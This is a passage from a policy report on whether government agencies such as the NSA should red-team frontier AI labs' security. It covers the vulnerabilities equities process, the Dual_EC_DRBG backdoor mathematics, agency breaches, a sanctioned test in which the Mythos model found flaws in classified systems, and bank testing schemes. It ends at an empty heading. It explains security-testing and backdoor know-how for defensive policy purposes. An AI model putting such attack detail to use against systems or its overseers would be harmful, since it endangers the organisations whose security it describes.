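Opponents of new rules argue that labs already have strong reasons to protect their technology, and that the best way to stay ahead of China is to let labs innovate quickly. Government tests would take up engineers' time, and staff might have to wait months for clearances. The testers might also be too slow to be useful. In Eligible Receiver, about 16 months passed between the start of Minihan's campaign for permission and the first attack. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that the performance of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, the performance of a lab's models would double four times before the testers arrived, and the lab might have replaced many of the systems the testers had prepared to attack.

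Nevo answers that the government should develop strong security measures now without making labs adopt them all immediately. That is a reasonable defence of research into better security, but it doesn't apply to the quarterly exercises and compulsory repairs he proposes, which would take up a lab's time from the start.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities. It proposes that the government share the cost of security and impose the strictest rules, including government-audited data centres, only on the riskiest models. Most AI companies would avoid these rules, but the frontier labs probably would not, because the criteria for high risk include autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, and the leading labs' models are already improving at both.

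The delay is a better argument for making the programme permanent than for not having one. Minihan spent most of those 16 months getting permission, and a standing agreement with each lab would avoid repeating that. Many of the weaknesses testers find are also much older than the latest models. The NSA's team exploited bad passwords in 1997, and CISA's team was still doing so in 2026.

Government testers would find it harder to keep up with the labs' technology, since the Pentagon's testers already lack some of the necessary skills in AI and cloud systems. Banerjee and Aarne would leave attacks on models to private specialists, but the intelligence teams would probably need the specialists' help too, because a lab's training clusters and internal AI agents have little in common with an ordinary office network.

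## Can an agency that breaks into systems be trusted to assess them?

The government testers best able to imitate a foreign intelligence service work for an intelligence service themselves. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so a lab that invites its testers in has to wonder which job they are doing. The worry rests on three premises:

1. The agency gains from some software flaws by keeping them secret.
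2. A test of a lab would show the agency such flaws.
3. Outsiders cannot see which flaws the agency reports and which it keeps.

If all three are true, outsiders can't distinguish an honest report from one that omits the most valuable finding, even if the agency has never cheated. This is mainly a problem for good results. If the testers report a route to the model weights, the lab can confirm it by following the route, but nobody can check a finding that the testers left out.

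### What the agency gains from silence

The first premise is true of the NSA in general. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) describes the US government as one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive hacking, partly through zero-days. Daniel helped oversee decisions about zero-days when he was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. But Healey and Daniel also write that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. In January 2020, the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, and let Microsoft credit it publicly.

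The temptation to keep a flaw secret depends on the type of flaw. Much of what a red team finds is specific to the organisation, such as a weak password or a badly configured server. The NSA would have little reason to hide flaws like these in an American lab, because it has little use for them and the US government wants the lab's secrets kept from China. It has far more to gain from a flaw in software that foreign targets also use. For example, American and Chinese labs run their models with some of the same open-source software. If NSA testers found a flaw in that software at an American lab, the agency might be able to use it against a Chinese lab, but a public patch would protect both labs.

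So the agency would be most tempted to keep quiet about zero-days in widely used products. These are also the flaws a private team is most likely to miss, which is one of the main reasons to involve an intelligence agency.

AI may be weakening the temptation to keep flaws secret, because a secret flaw is worth less if someone else's model will soon find it. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse to share and patch flaws found by AI (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold it, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Flaws that AI models can't yet find will probably keep their value, and may become more valuable as the easier ones disappear.

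### What a test would show the agency

How far the second premise holds depends on the design of the test. If the testers used zero-days the NSA already had, they would learn of no new flaws by doing so. But they would then have to either report those flaws and lose the use of them, or leave the lab exposed to an attack they knew would work. An assumed-breach test avoids some of this difficulty because the testers start inside the network, so the agency doesn't have to use or reveal a zero-day to get in. The testers could still discover new flaws further inside.

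Testers would see much else on the way to the model weights, possibly including unreleased models and research results. Some of that could be more useful to a code-breaking agency than any single security flaw.

### How the government decides which flaws to keep

The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it for its own use. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The White House published the charter after calls for openness that followed a leak of NSA hacking tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*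 (2017).

An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies then tries to agree on what to do, and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to a higher level. The board reviews each flaw it keeps secret once a year.

| Interest | Questions the board considers |
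|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? Could others find the flaw, and how much harm could they do? Would users install a patch? |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | How useful is the flaw, and could the government get the same result in another way? |
| Relations with industry | What would happen if companies learned that the government had known? |
| Relations with other countries | How would disclosure or secrecy affect them? |

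The charter doesn't assign weights to its questions, so two conscientious boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw. Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, ran the process at the White House when the charter came out. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his reason for keeping some flaws secret, which is to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked."

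Several exceptions would affect a test of a lab. The process doesn't cover misconfigurations, so the agency would have to report them only if its agreement with the lab required it. Agencies that find a flaw in NSA-approved cryptography must take it to the NSA, which submits it to the board. The government may also have agreed with a foreign partner or a private company not to disclose a flaw. A broker selling a zero-day could insist on such an agreement.

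The charter doesn't guarantee that a zero-day found on a lab's premises would appear in the report the lab receives. It applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, and an earlier U.S. government policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), explicitly included flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government. Unless the lab had secured a different arrangement, the board could plausibly consider a flaw from the test and decide not to tell the lab.

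The third premise is true at least for the public, which sees very little of what the board decides. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that it reviewed internally, but it didn't say how often it had used them first. An unclassified report to Congress counted 39 flaws that the government disclosed in 2023. Ten of them had been reviewed in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them secret until then. The report didn't give the number of flaws still secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share it discloses.

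### What section 710 would change

The charter predates the current generation of AI and doesn't mention flaws specific to AI systems. Section 710 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, would give the NSA's director 90 days to judge whether the existing process can handle such flaws. The bill's definition of them includes weaknesses that let someone steal or extract a model, poison its training data, or bypass its safety and access controls.

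If the director decided that the process was inadequate and that the public interest justified reviewing such flaws, the NSA would have 30 days to create a way to review them. The director would also have to brief the congressional intelligence committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding and whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the case for disclosure.

The section could help a lab by making agencies submit flaws in AI systems that they might otherwise treat as outside the rules. But it would leave the judgement to the NSA's director, whose agency gains from some of those flaws. The director would have to consult the heads of the CIA and the FBI, which also use hacking, but could choose whether to consult CISA or the Commerce Department. The section does not require the government to tell a lab about a flaw or to publish the director's findings. It is also unclear whether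 a weakness in the data centre around a model would count, because the bill defines an AI system by its ability to generate outputs such as predictions and decisions.

### A suspicious random number generator

The strongest historical evidence against trusting the NSA as an adviser is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to read encrypted messages. The NSA designed and promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard.

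The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that has a rule for adding its points together. It also holds a secret number, *s*. To produce output, it multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the result. To get its next secret number, it multiplies *P* by *s*. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

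*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the next secret number, and so everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator omitted 16 bits of each result, but an eavesdropper could try all 65,536 possibilities.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from its recommendations the following year. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

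Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says outright that the NSA inserted a backdoor. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence is circumstantial, but it is strong. Inserting a backdoor is also worse than keeping quiet about someone else's mistake, because the NSA was advising as a trusted expert on defence. A lab that asked the agency how to repair its systems would rely on the same kind of advice.

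The agency may not have been the only one to benefit. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that somebody had replaced the *Q* in them with a different point.

### Elliptic curves that were probably innocent

A second case looked almost as suspicious. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet's security came to depend on. Each came from a "seed", a starting number that a standard procedure turned into part of the curve's formula. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected the agency of trying many seeds until it found a curve that only it could break.

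In October 2026 Anthropic, with the help of its Claude model, traced the ECDSA curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the earlier, mistaken theory that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. He also explains why it leaves little room for a backdoor. Two cryptographers had described a way to choose a weak curve that relied on having roughly 10²¹ possible seeds, or about 70 bits. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion choices,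 about a trillionth of the number needed.

The program produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda's figure of 16 allows for the skipped seeds, and he now recommends the curves over their best-known rival.

In both cases the NSA supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard. It probably had a backdoor in one standard and not in the other, but outsiders couldn't reliably tell the difference from its behaviour. The agency's secrecy made people trust it less even where it seems to have done nothing wrong. Most of the suspicion about the curves was removed 26 years later, by a calculation that anyone could repeat. An agency that tested a lab would be easier to believe if it also provided evidence that anyone could check.

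### The NSA's requests on code-breaking research

By December 2026, the labs had results that a code-breaking agency would want. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but hadn't done so. The administration asked them to pause.

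A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that all three companies did so at the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the agency was considering further rules, under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the NSA.

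The requests have a good defensive reason. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. On 2 December the agency also joined American technology companies in warning that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed, and issued advice on moving to stronger ones. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

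A first look would nevertheless let the NSA exploit a weakness before the people who could fix it knew about it. None of the reports shows that the agency has done this or plans to. But a lab choosing an assessor would have to consider that NSA testers might enter the network where the lab stores results the agency wants to see.

The requests could also lead the NSA to exaggerate weaknesses instead of hiding them. If the agency wanted to restrict a lab's research, a finding that the lab couldn't protect that research would help justify the restriction.

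### Customer, regulator and opponent

Spying isn't the US government's only interest in the labs, and its other roles could distort a test too.

| Role | Example from 2026 | How it might distort a test |
|---|---|---|
| Code-breaker | The NSA considers asking for a first look at results | Testers might leave out a useful flaw |
| Customer | The NSA uses Anthropic's models on its own work | Officials might go easy on a supplier they need |
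| Regulator | The Commerce Department's licence rule led Anthropic to disable two models | The lab might hide weaknesses to avoid new restrictions |
| Opponent | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued | Officials might use a bad result against the company |
| Promoter | The White House wants American labs to stay ahead of China | Officials might play down a bad result |

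Some of these interests favour a harsh result and others a mild one, and outsiders wouldn't know which had most influenced the officials' report. A private firm's commercial conflict is usually simpler, and the firm can disclose it, as Irregular's researchers did. An intelligence agency can hardly disclose that it left a flaw out of its report because it was using that flaw in an operation.

### The view from other countries

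Foreign users have stronger reasons to distrust the NSA than Americans do, because the agency's job includes spying on foreigners. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. The two services had rigged many of the machines so that their codes were easy to break. The same year, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance.

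A German company could still learn something from an NSA test. The NSA wants to keep Chinese spies out of American labs, so the company might reasonably believe an NSA report that a lab would resist them. But the report wouldn't show that the company's own data was safe from the NSA. Americans would probably react the same way if a Chinese intelligence service vouched for Moonshot's security.

The proposed rules on cryptography would widen this division. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the policy would fail because foreign companies would continue the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If he is right, foreign labs will have similar results, and their governments will want to test those labs' security without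 American help.

### Separating defence from spying

The most direct remedy is to give the testing to an agency that doesn't spy. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged that branch with its spying branch in 2016, arguing that each needed the other's knowledge. In 2019 it created a cybersecurity directorate.

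France and Germany keep their national cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, outside their foreign intelligence services. In the United States, CISA is already separate from the NSA and has an experienced red team, but it is short of money.

But a purely defensive agency has no spies of its own, so it would lack the stock of zero-days and much of the experience that make the NSA useful as a tester. It could borrow NSA staff for a test, but they would later take whatever they had learned back to the NSA. A separate agency would therefore help most with the parts of a test that need little secret knowledge, such as checking repairs and deciding what goes into the lab's report.

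### A ban on using the findings to attack

A lab could let the NSA test it if the agency agreed to report every flaw to the lab and to whoever can fix it, and to use none of them for spying. The agreement would have to exempt these flaws from the equities process, because otherwise the board could overrule the testers. A law would bind the agency more firmly than a contract, especially if it punished officials who broke it.

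The weakness of any such ban is that testers can't forget what they have seen. One of them might mention a promising piece of software to a colleague in the hacking unit, who could then find the same flaw, seemingly independently. Nobody could easily prove where the idea came from.

The lab would be better placed than the public to notice if the agency withheld flaws, because it owns the systems. It could record what the testers did and compare the record with their report. It could also plant flaws that a spy would want to keep secret. A lab whose models find real zero-days could use some that it was still reporting to the software's makers. If the testers found ten planted flaws and the agency withheld each independently with a probability of one in five, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one missing from the report (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

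Testers might omit a planted flaw from their report only because they didn't find it, so the lab would need records showing that they had found it before concluding that they withheld it. Testers who suspected a trap could also report every planted flaw and withhold one the lab hadn't planted. And because the lab would be giving real zero-days to an agency that wants them, it should use only flaws whose patches are nearly ready.

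### Independent inspectors

Unlike the lab, an inspector with the right clearances could read the testers' notes, compare them with what the lab received, and check whether the hacking unit later used anything from the test. The NSA already has an inspector general, and Congress has its intelligence committees, so the government wouldn't have to create the role.

The inspector's independence would matter as much as their access. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, leaving the board unable to do much of its work. An inspector the president can remove would not reassure someone who distrusts the president's intelligence agencies. A fixed term and a duty to report to Congress would help, though foreigners would still rely on American officials to police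 each other.

Inspectors also need technical help. A lawyer could confirm that an agency had followed its procedures but miss that two differently worded notes described the same flaw.

### The British arrangement

Britain's defensive agency, the NCSC, is part of its spy agency, GCHQ, but has an important role in deciding whether to disclose security flaws. Under rules that GCHQ published in 2018, a panel of experts considers a flaw first. If its members disagree, the case goes to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive leads the committee that oversees the process. Ministers can become involved in exceptional cases. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides outside oversight.

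The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives its defenders access to GCHQ's knowledge of foreign attackers, and they have disclosed some flaws that would be valuable to attackers. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malicious software spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking on anything.

The British rules still require outsiders to trust GCHQ. Its director is senior to the head of the NCSC, and the public can't see which flaws GCHQ keeps secret. The rules also have exceptions, including for flaws that a partner has shared in confidence. If the British tested an American lab, a user who distrusted the NSA would have little reason to trust GCHQ, because the two agencies work so closely together.

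The American government could copy the most useful part of this model without moving any agency. It could take the secretariat of the equities process away from the NSA and give CISA the deciding vote on any flaw found while testing a private company. The NSA could still argue for keeping a flaw secret, but it would have to persuade an agency whose main job is to get flaws fixed.

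## Do the agencies' own breaches disqualify them?

Even an agency that reported every flaw to the lab would have to keep its own copy of the findings safe. The NSA and the CIA have both lost some of their most sensitive secrets, and intruders have broken into CISA. A lab could therefore doubt whether such agencies are competent to judge its defences or to keep a list of its weaknesses safe.

### What the agencies lost

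In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the NSA's computers in Hawaii, copied classified documents and gave many of them to journalists. A House intelligence committee review put the number he copied at more than 1.5 million, though Snowden's supporters disputed parts of the review. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access to its systems, or fully installed the technology to monitor them.

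The same year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to spread between computers. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, an attack that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a *New York Times* report that North Korean and Russian attacks with the stolen tools cost more than $10 billion. The US government has not published a review of the loss or explained how the tools got out.

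The CIA did review its worst loss. According to its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016 from the network where the agency developed its hacking tools. The range is so wide because the CIA didn't monitor what people did on the network. Users shared administrators' passwords, could copy files to removable drives, and had access to old data indefinitely. The agency discovered the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools, which it called "Vault 7". IOL reports that the leak forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations. The task force admitted that if a state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still not have known.

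The intrusion at CISA in January 2024 is the closest precedent for the theft of a lab's test results. It began four days after CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in products from the software company Ivanti. Hackers broke into one of CISA's own Ivanti devices, installed a web shell and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) warned chemical companies that the intruders might have gained access to the companies' security plans and vulnerability assessments. Investigators found no sign that anyone had copied the data. CISA had encrypted it, and the intruders couldn't reach the keys.

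### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

CISA had another lapse in 2026, when a contractor left dozens of its internal passwords and keys in a public online folder called "Private CISA" for almost six months. Krebs (2026) reports in *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* that the agency took more than 48 hours to cancel many of the credentials after he alerted it. The researcher who found the folder said CISA had already ignored nine automated warnings. CISA said its logs showed that nobody had used the credentials outside its own systems. According to *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own incident response playbook* (Constantin, 2026), CISA had lost a third of its staff and had to write a response plan during the incident.

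CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, was slow to recognise a different attack. In late May and early June, hackers got into the network the department uses to share sensitive but unclassified information with state and local governments (SC Media, *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform*, 2026). Officials twice dismissed the intrusion as a false alarm (DiMolfetta, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, 2026). The GAO is now examining the case and will probably criticise the department for telling Congress late, according to DiMolfetta's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (2026).

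The FBI lost personal details of thousands of its employees because a contractor from the consulting company Accenture failed to install a patch. Winter and Satter (2026), in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, report that former officials considered the breach a major blow to the bureau's operational security.

Other recent cases involved insiders with access to secrets. In 2022 an intern at GCHQ copied top secret files onto his work phone and took them home. He was sentenced to six years in prison for that offence (Crown Prosecution Service, 2025, *Former GCHQ intern jailed for taking top secret files home*). Nathan Laatsch, an employee of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had worked with its insider threat division, which is supposed to catch employees who leak secrets. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to trying to give secrets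 to a foreign government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*).

### What Mythos found in classified systems

In 2026, American intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in their own classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that within hours Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

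Twelve days later an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). An attacker who finds a flaw may still be unable to use it. For example, a model might notice that a server runs outdated software but fail to take it over because another defence blocks the attack.

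Neither account is well documented. Warner was repeating what he said Rudd had reported, the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official also didn't say how many systems had flaws, or whether Mythos later exploited any of them. The milder account is safer to rely on because it claims less. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that this was a red-team exercise and that nobody has claimed an outsider broke in.

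Even the milder account should worry a lab, because an agency would probably store a classified report on the lab's weaknesses in this kind of system. Such systems are normally cut off from the internet, so a foreign service would first need a way in, whereas Snowden and the CIA employee already had access. It counts in the agencies' favour that they went looking for the flaws.

### Can an agency that gets hacked judge a lab?

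An agency that has failed to protect its own secrets may still be able to judge how well others protect theirs, because attack and defence require different things. A few skilled people can break into a network if they find one way in. Keeping intruders out of a large agency requires thousands of people to install patches, protect passwords and follow tedious rules every day for years.

An agency can be excellent at attacking other systems and careless about securing its own. The CIA's task force concluded that the unit that lost its tools had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Two other states chose to use the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, which confirms the NSA's skill at attack.

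The lab also doesn't need to rely on the testers' reputation to accept that an attack succeeded, because it can retrace their route itself. This is true whether or not the NSA has lost documents of its own.

The agencies' records matter more when outsiders must rely on an official's opinion. The CIA had certified and accredited the network from which Vault 7 was stolen, and the network met all the agency's requirements at the time. If officials checked a lab's paperwork in the same way and declared the lab secure, outsiders would have little reason to believe them. A lab would also be right to be wary of advice on spotting intruders from a department that twice dismissed a real intrusion.

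### Could a spy steal the findings from the agency?

The risk that the testers' files will be stolen is a stronger reason for a lab to refuse a government test. Testers who reached the weights would write down how they did it. Their files might also include network plans, the names of staff with special access, and weaknesses the lab hadn't yet fixed. A foreign service that stole those files could save months of work and avoid much of the risk of being caught.

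An agency's skill in attack doesn't reduce this danger, because its best hackers can't stop a colleague from walking out with the files. The lab can't do much about it either, because it doesn't control the agency's security. If one agency tested several labs, a single theft could expose them all. A theft by a state might also go unnoticed, as the CIA's task force admitted about its own loss.

An agency that keeps a copy of the findings gives a thief a second place to steal them from, even if the lab's own copy is on a less secure network.

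Whether a test is worth this risk can depend on whether the lab makes repairs afterwards. Suppose a lab has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in the next year, and a test followed by prompt repairs would cut that to 12 per cent. Suppose also that a hostile state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the findings from the agency, and that the findings would give it an even chance of reaching the weights. This adds a separate risk of 2.5 per cent. With prompt repairs, the lab's total risk is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.88 × 0.975), which is still lower than before the test. If the lab repairs nothing, the total rises to 22 per cent (1 − 0.80 × 0.975), so the test has made it less secure.

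### How to protect the findings

The agency could leave the detailed findings at the lab. Its testers would write their report on a computer there with no network connection, and officials who needed the details would visit to read them. The agency would take away only a short summary that didn't explain how to repeat the attack.

The lab might then be tempted to edit an embarrassing report. The agency could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file and that changes if even one letter does. The code would reveal nothing useful about the contents. An inspector checking whether the agency had withheld flaws could read the full record at the lab.

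This arrangement has drawbacks. The testers would still remember much of what they had seen, and the agency would find it harder to warn one lab about a weakness it had found at another. The lab would also need somewhere safe to keep the report, which might be hard to find if the testers had just shown that they could get into any of its systems.

If the agency has to keep the details, it can divide access to them. For instance, it could hold the encrypted report while the lab held the key, so a thief would have to steal from both. Encryption probably protected the chemical companies' data in 2024. After Vault 7, the CIA's task force recommended dividing up knowledge, tools and people. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. But encryption can't stop an insider from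 copying a report while authorised staff have it open.

Deleting the findings after the lab has made its repairs would limit how much a later thief could take. In January 2024, CISA still held the chemical companies' files from as far back as 2007, although Congress had let the programme that collected them expire the previous July.

An American agency can't simply promise to delete its files, because federal law lets it destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The lab and the agency would need to agree before the test on how to handle the files. Some findings would also have to be kept for years, such as a weakness in a chip that nobody can fix until the next generation. Those need the strictest protection, because a thief could still use them long after the test.

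The agency should also promise to tell the lab quickly if it suspects a theft. CISA wrote to the chemical companies on 20 June 2024, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion. During a similar delay, a foreign service could exploit weaknesses the lab had not yet fixed, and the lab would not know that repairs were urgent. With prompt notice, the lab could disconnect the affected systems or move the weights.

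### Private firms get hacked too

Private assessors have been breached too. In December 2020 the American security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers' defences. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, blamed "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities", and DW reports that the hackers were mainly after information about FireEye's government customers. FireEye had seen no sign that they took any customer data.

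Claims Journal (2020) describes the tools stolen from FireEye as equivalent to real malware. The report that Schneier quotes says they were probably less useful than the NSA's, because FireEye had based them largely on malware already seen in other attacks. FireEye also published ways to detect and block its tools when it announced the theft. The CIA's hacking unit had prepared nothing similar for its own tools.

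FireEye's investigation then uncovered a much wider spying campaign that had reached US government networks (Ashdown, *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service*). The firm had just been hacked itself, yet it found intruders whom the government's own defenders had missed, which is further evidence that a breach doesn't prove incompetence.

In other cases the thieves took information that could help them attack a company's customers. Hackers who broke into RSA in 2011 stole data about the login devices it sold, and either they or others then used it to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In October 2025 the network equipment maker F5 disclosed that a state had stolen details of flaws it was still fixing and of how some customers had set up their equipment. Insiders can also misuse such information. In 2022 an employee of HackerOne, which passes researchers' reports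 of flaws to companies, used confidential reports to claim rewards from its customers.

Nobody can say whether agencies or private firms lose secrets more often, because both can keep quiet about many of their losses. The two groups also overlap. Snowden worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and the folder of CISA passwords belonged to an employee of Nightwing, a private company that sells the government security and intelligence services (SC Media's *CISA shares postmortem of GitHub credential leak*).

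A private firm that tests several labs would collect the same dangerous set of files as an agency, and might keep them on computers connected to the internet. But a lab could more easily make the firm leave its findings on the premises, delete its notes and pay damages if it broke the agreement.

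## Would a mixed team be more credible than any single assessor?

Private testers lack a state's secret knowledge. Intelligence agencies have it, but outsiders have reasons to doubt what they report and how safely they store it. One response is to divide the work so that no single body has to be both expert and trustworthy in everything. *AI Security Priorities* ranked partnerships between governments and labs sixth for importance, though such partnerships would also bring business to Irregular. Financial regulators have divided the work this way for more than a decade. Their schemes are the best working model for frontier labs, but they stop well short of OC5.

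### How regulators divide up a bank test

British regulators launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014. A test begins when a regulator asks for one, sometimes after an incident, or when a firm volunteers. The Bank of England gives four parties separate jobs. The regulator oversees the test, a small group inside the firm manages it, one independent company researches likely attackers, and another attacks. The Bank of England's timetable has four phases:

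1. **Initiation (about 6 weeks).** The regulator picks the services to test. The firm lists the systems behind them, and the two agree on what the attackers should try to do. The firm then hires both companies.
2. **Threat intelligence (about 10 weeks).** The research company studies the firm as an attacker would and writes scenarios based on real attacks. The regulator comments on them at a three-hour workshop.
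3. **Penetration testing (about 14 weeks).** The testers attack live systems, usually reporting to the regulator every week. They then grade how well the defenders noticed and responded.
4. **Closure (about 4 weeks).** The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator follows its progress for six to twelve months or longer.

In practice a project takes 9 to 12 months on average.

Testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has left out vulnerable systems, warned its defenders or pressed for a more favourable report. If testers manipulate the results, the firm must report them to CREST, the industry body that accredits them. A lab that hired a single private assessor would have no such reporting rules unless it created them.

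The regulator doesn't need a detailed record of the firm's weaknesses, so the firm removes staff names, network addresses and configuration details before sharing a report. Anyone who stole the report from the regulator would then learn less. The firm could abuse this by removing too much, but its contracts with both companies must let the regulator ask for the companies' drafts.

TIBER-EU, the EU scheme that the ECB and national central banks published in 2018, follows much the same pattern. The ECB requires at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the secrecy, integrity and availability of the bank's systems. A lab test that followed TIBER-EU would have to cover tampering and sabotage as well as theft. One scenario may use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack. After the test, the defenders write their own account and replay the attack with the testers.

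An official called the test manager follows each European test and can refuse to recognise it if anyone has cheated. Otherwise the manager signs an attestation that the test met the rules, and authorities in other EU countries can rely on it. TIBER-EU is a handbook, and the ECB (2025) notes that only the EU's legislation on these tests is binding.

Several firms that depend on the same supplier can also join one pooled test, with at least one scenario aimed at the supplier. This would suit frontier labs, because a cloud company might accept one test for three labs more readily than three separate tests.

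### Who may carry out the tests

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) sets minimum standards for both companies.

| Requirement | Intelligence team | Attack team |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 people | 3 people |
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other members' experience | 2 years each | 2 years each |
| Past assignments, counted together | 3 | 5 |
| References for the company | 3 | 5 |

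Both companies must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence, and neither may have worked for the bank in a way that creates a conflict of interest. One company can supply both teams only if it keeps them strictly apart. In exceptional cases a bank may hire a team that does not meet all of these standards, but it must show the test manager how it will reduce the added risk.

CBEST relies more on examinations. The Bank of England accredits the testing companies, which must employ people who have passed CREST's tests in managing and carrying out simulated attacks. Labs would need an equivalent that covered training clusters and model weights.

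These standards protect banks from incompetent testers, but they don't guarantee a team that can imitate a state. The smallest permitted attack team could have nine years of experience between its three members. Banks can hire much stronger teams, and large banks probably do.

### What the tests found

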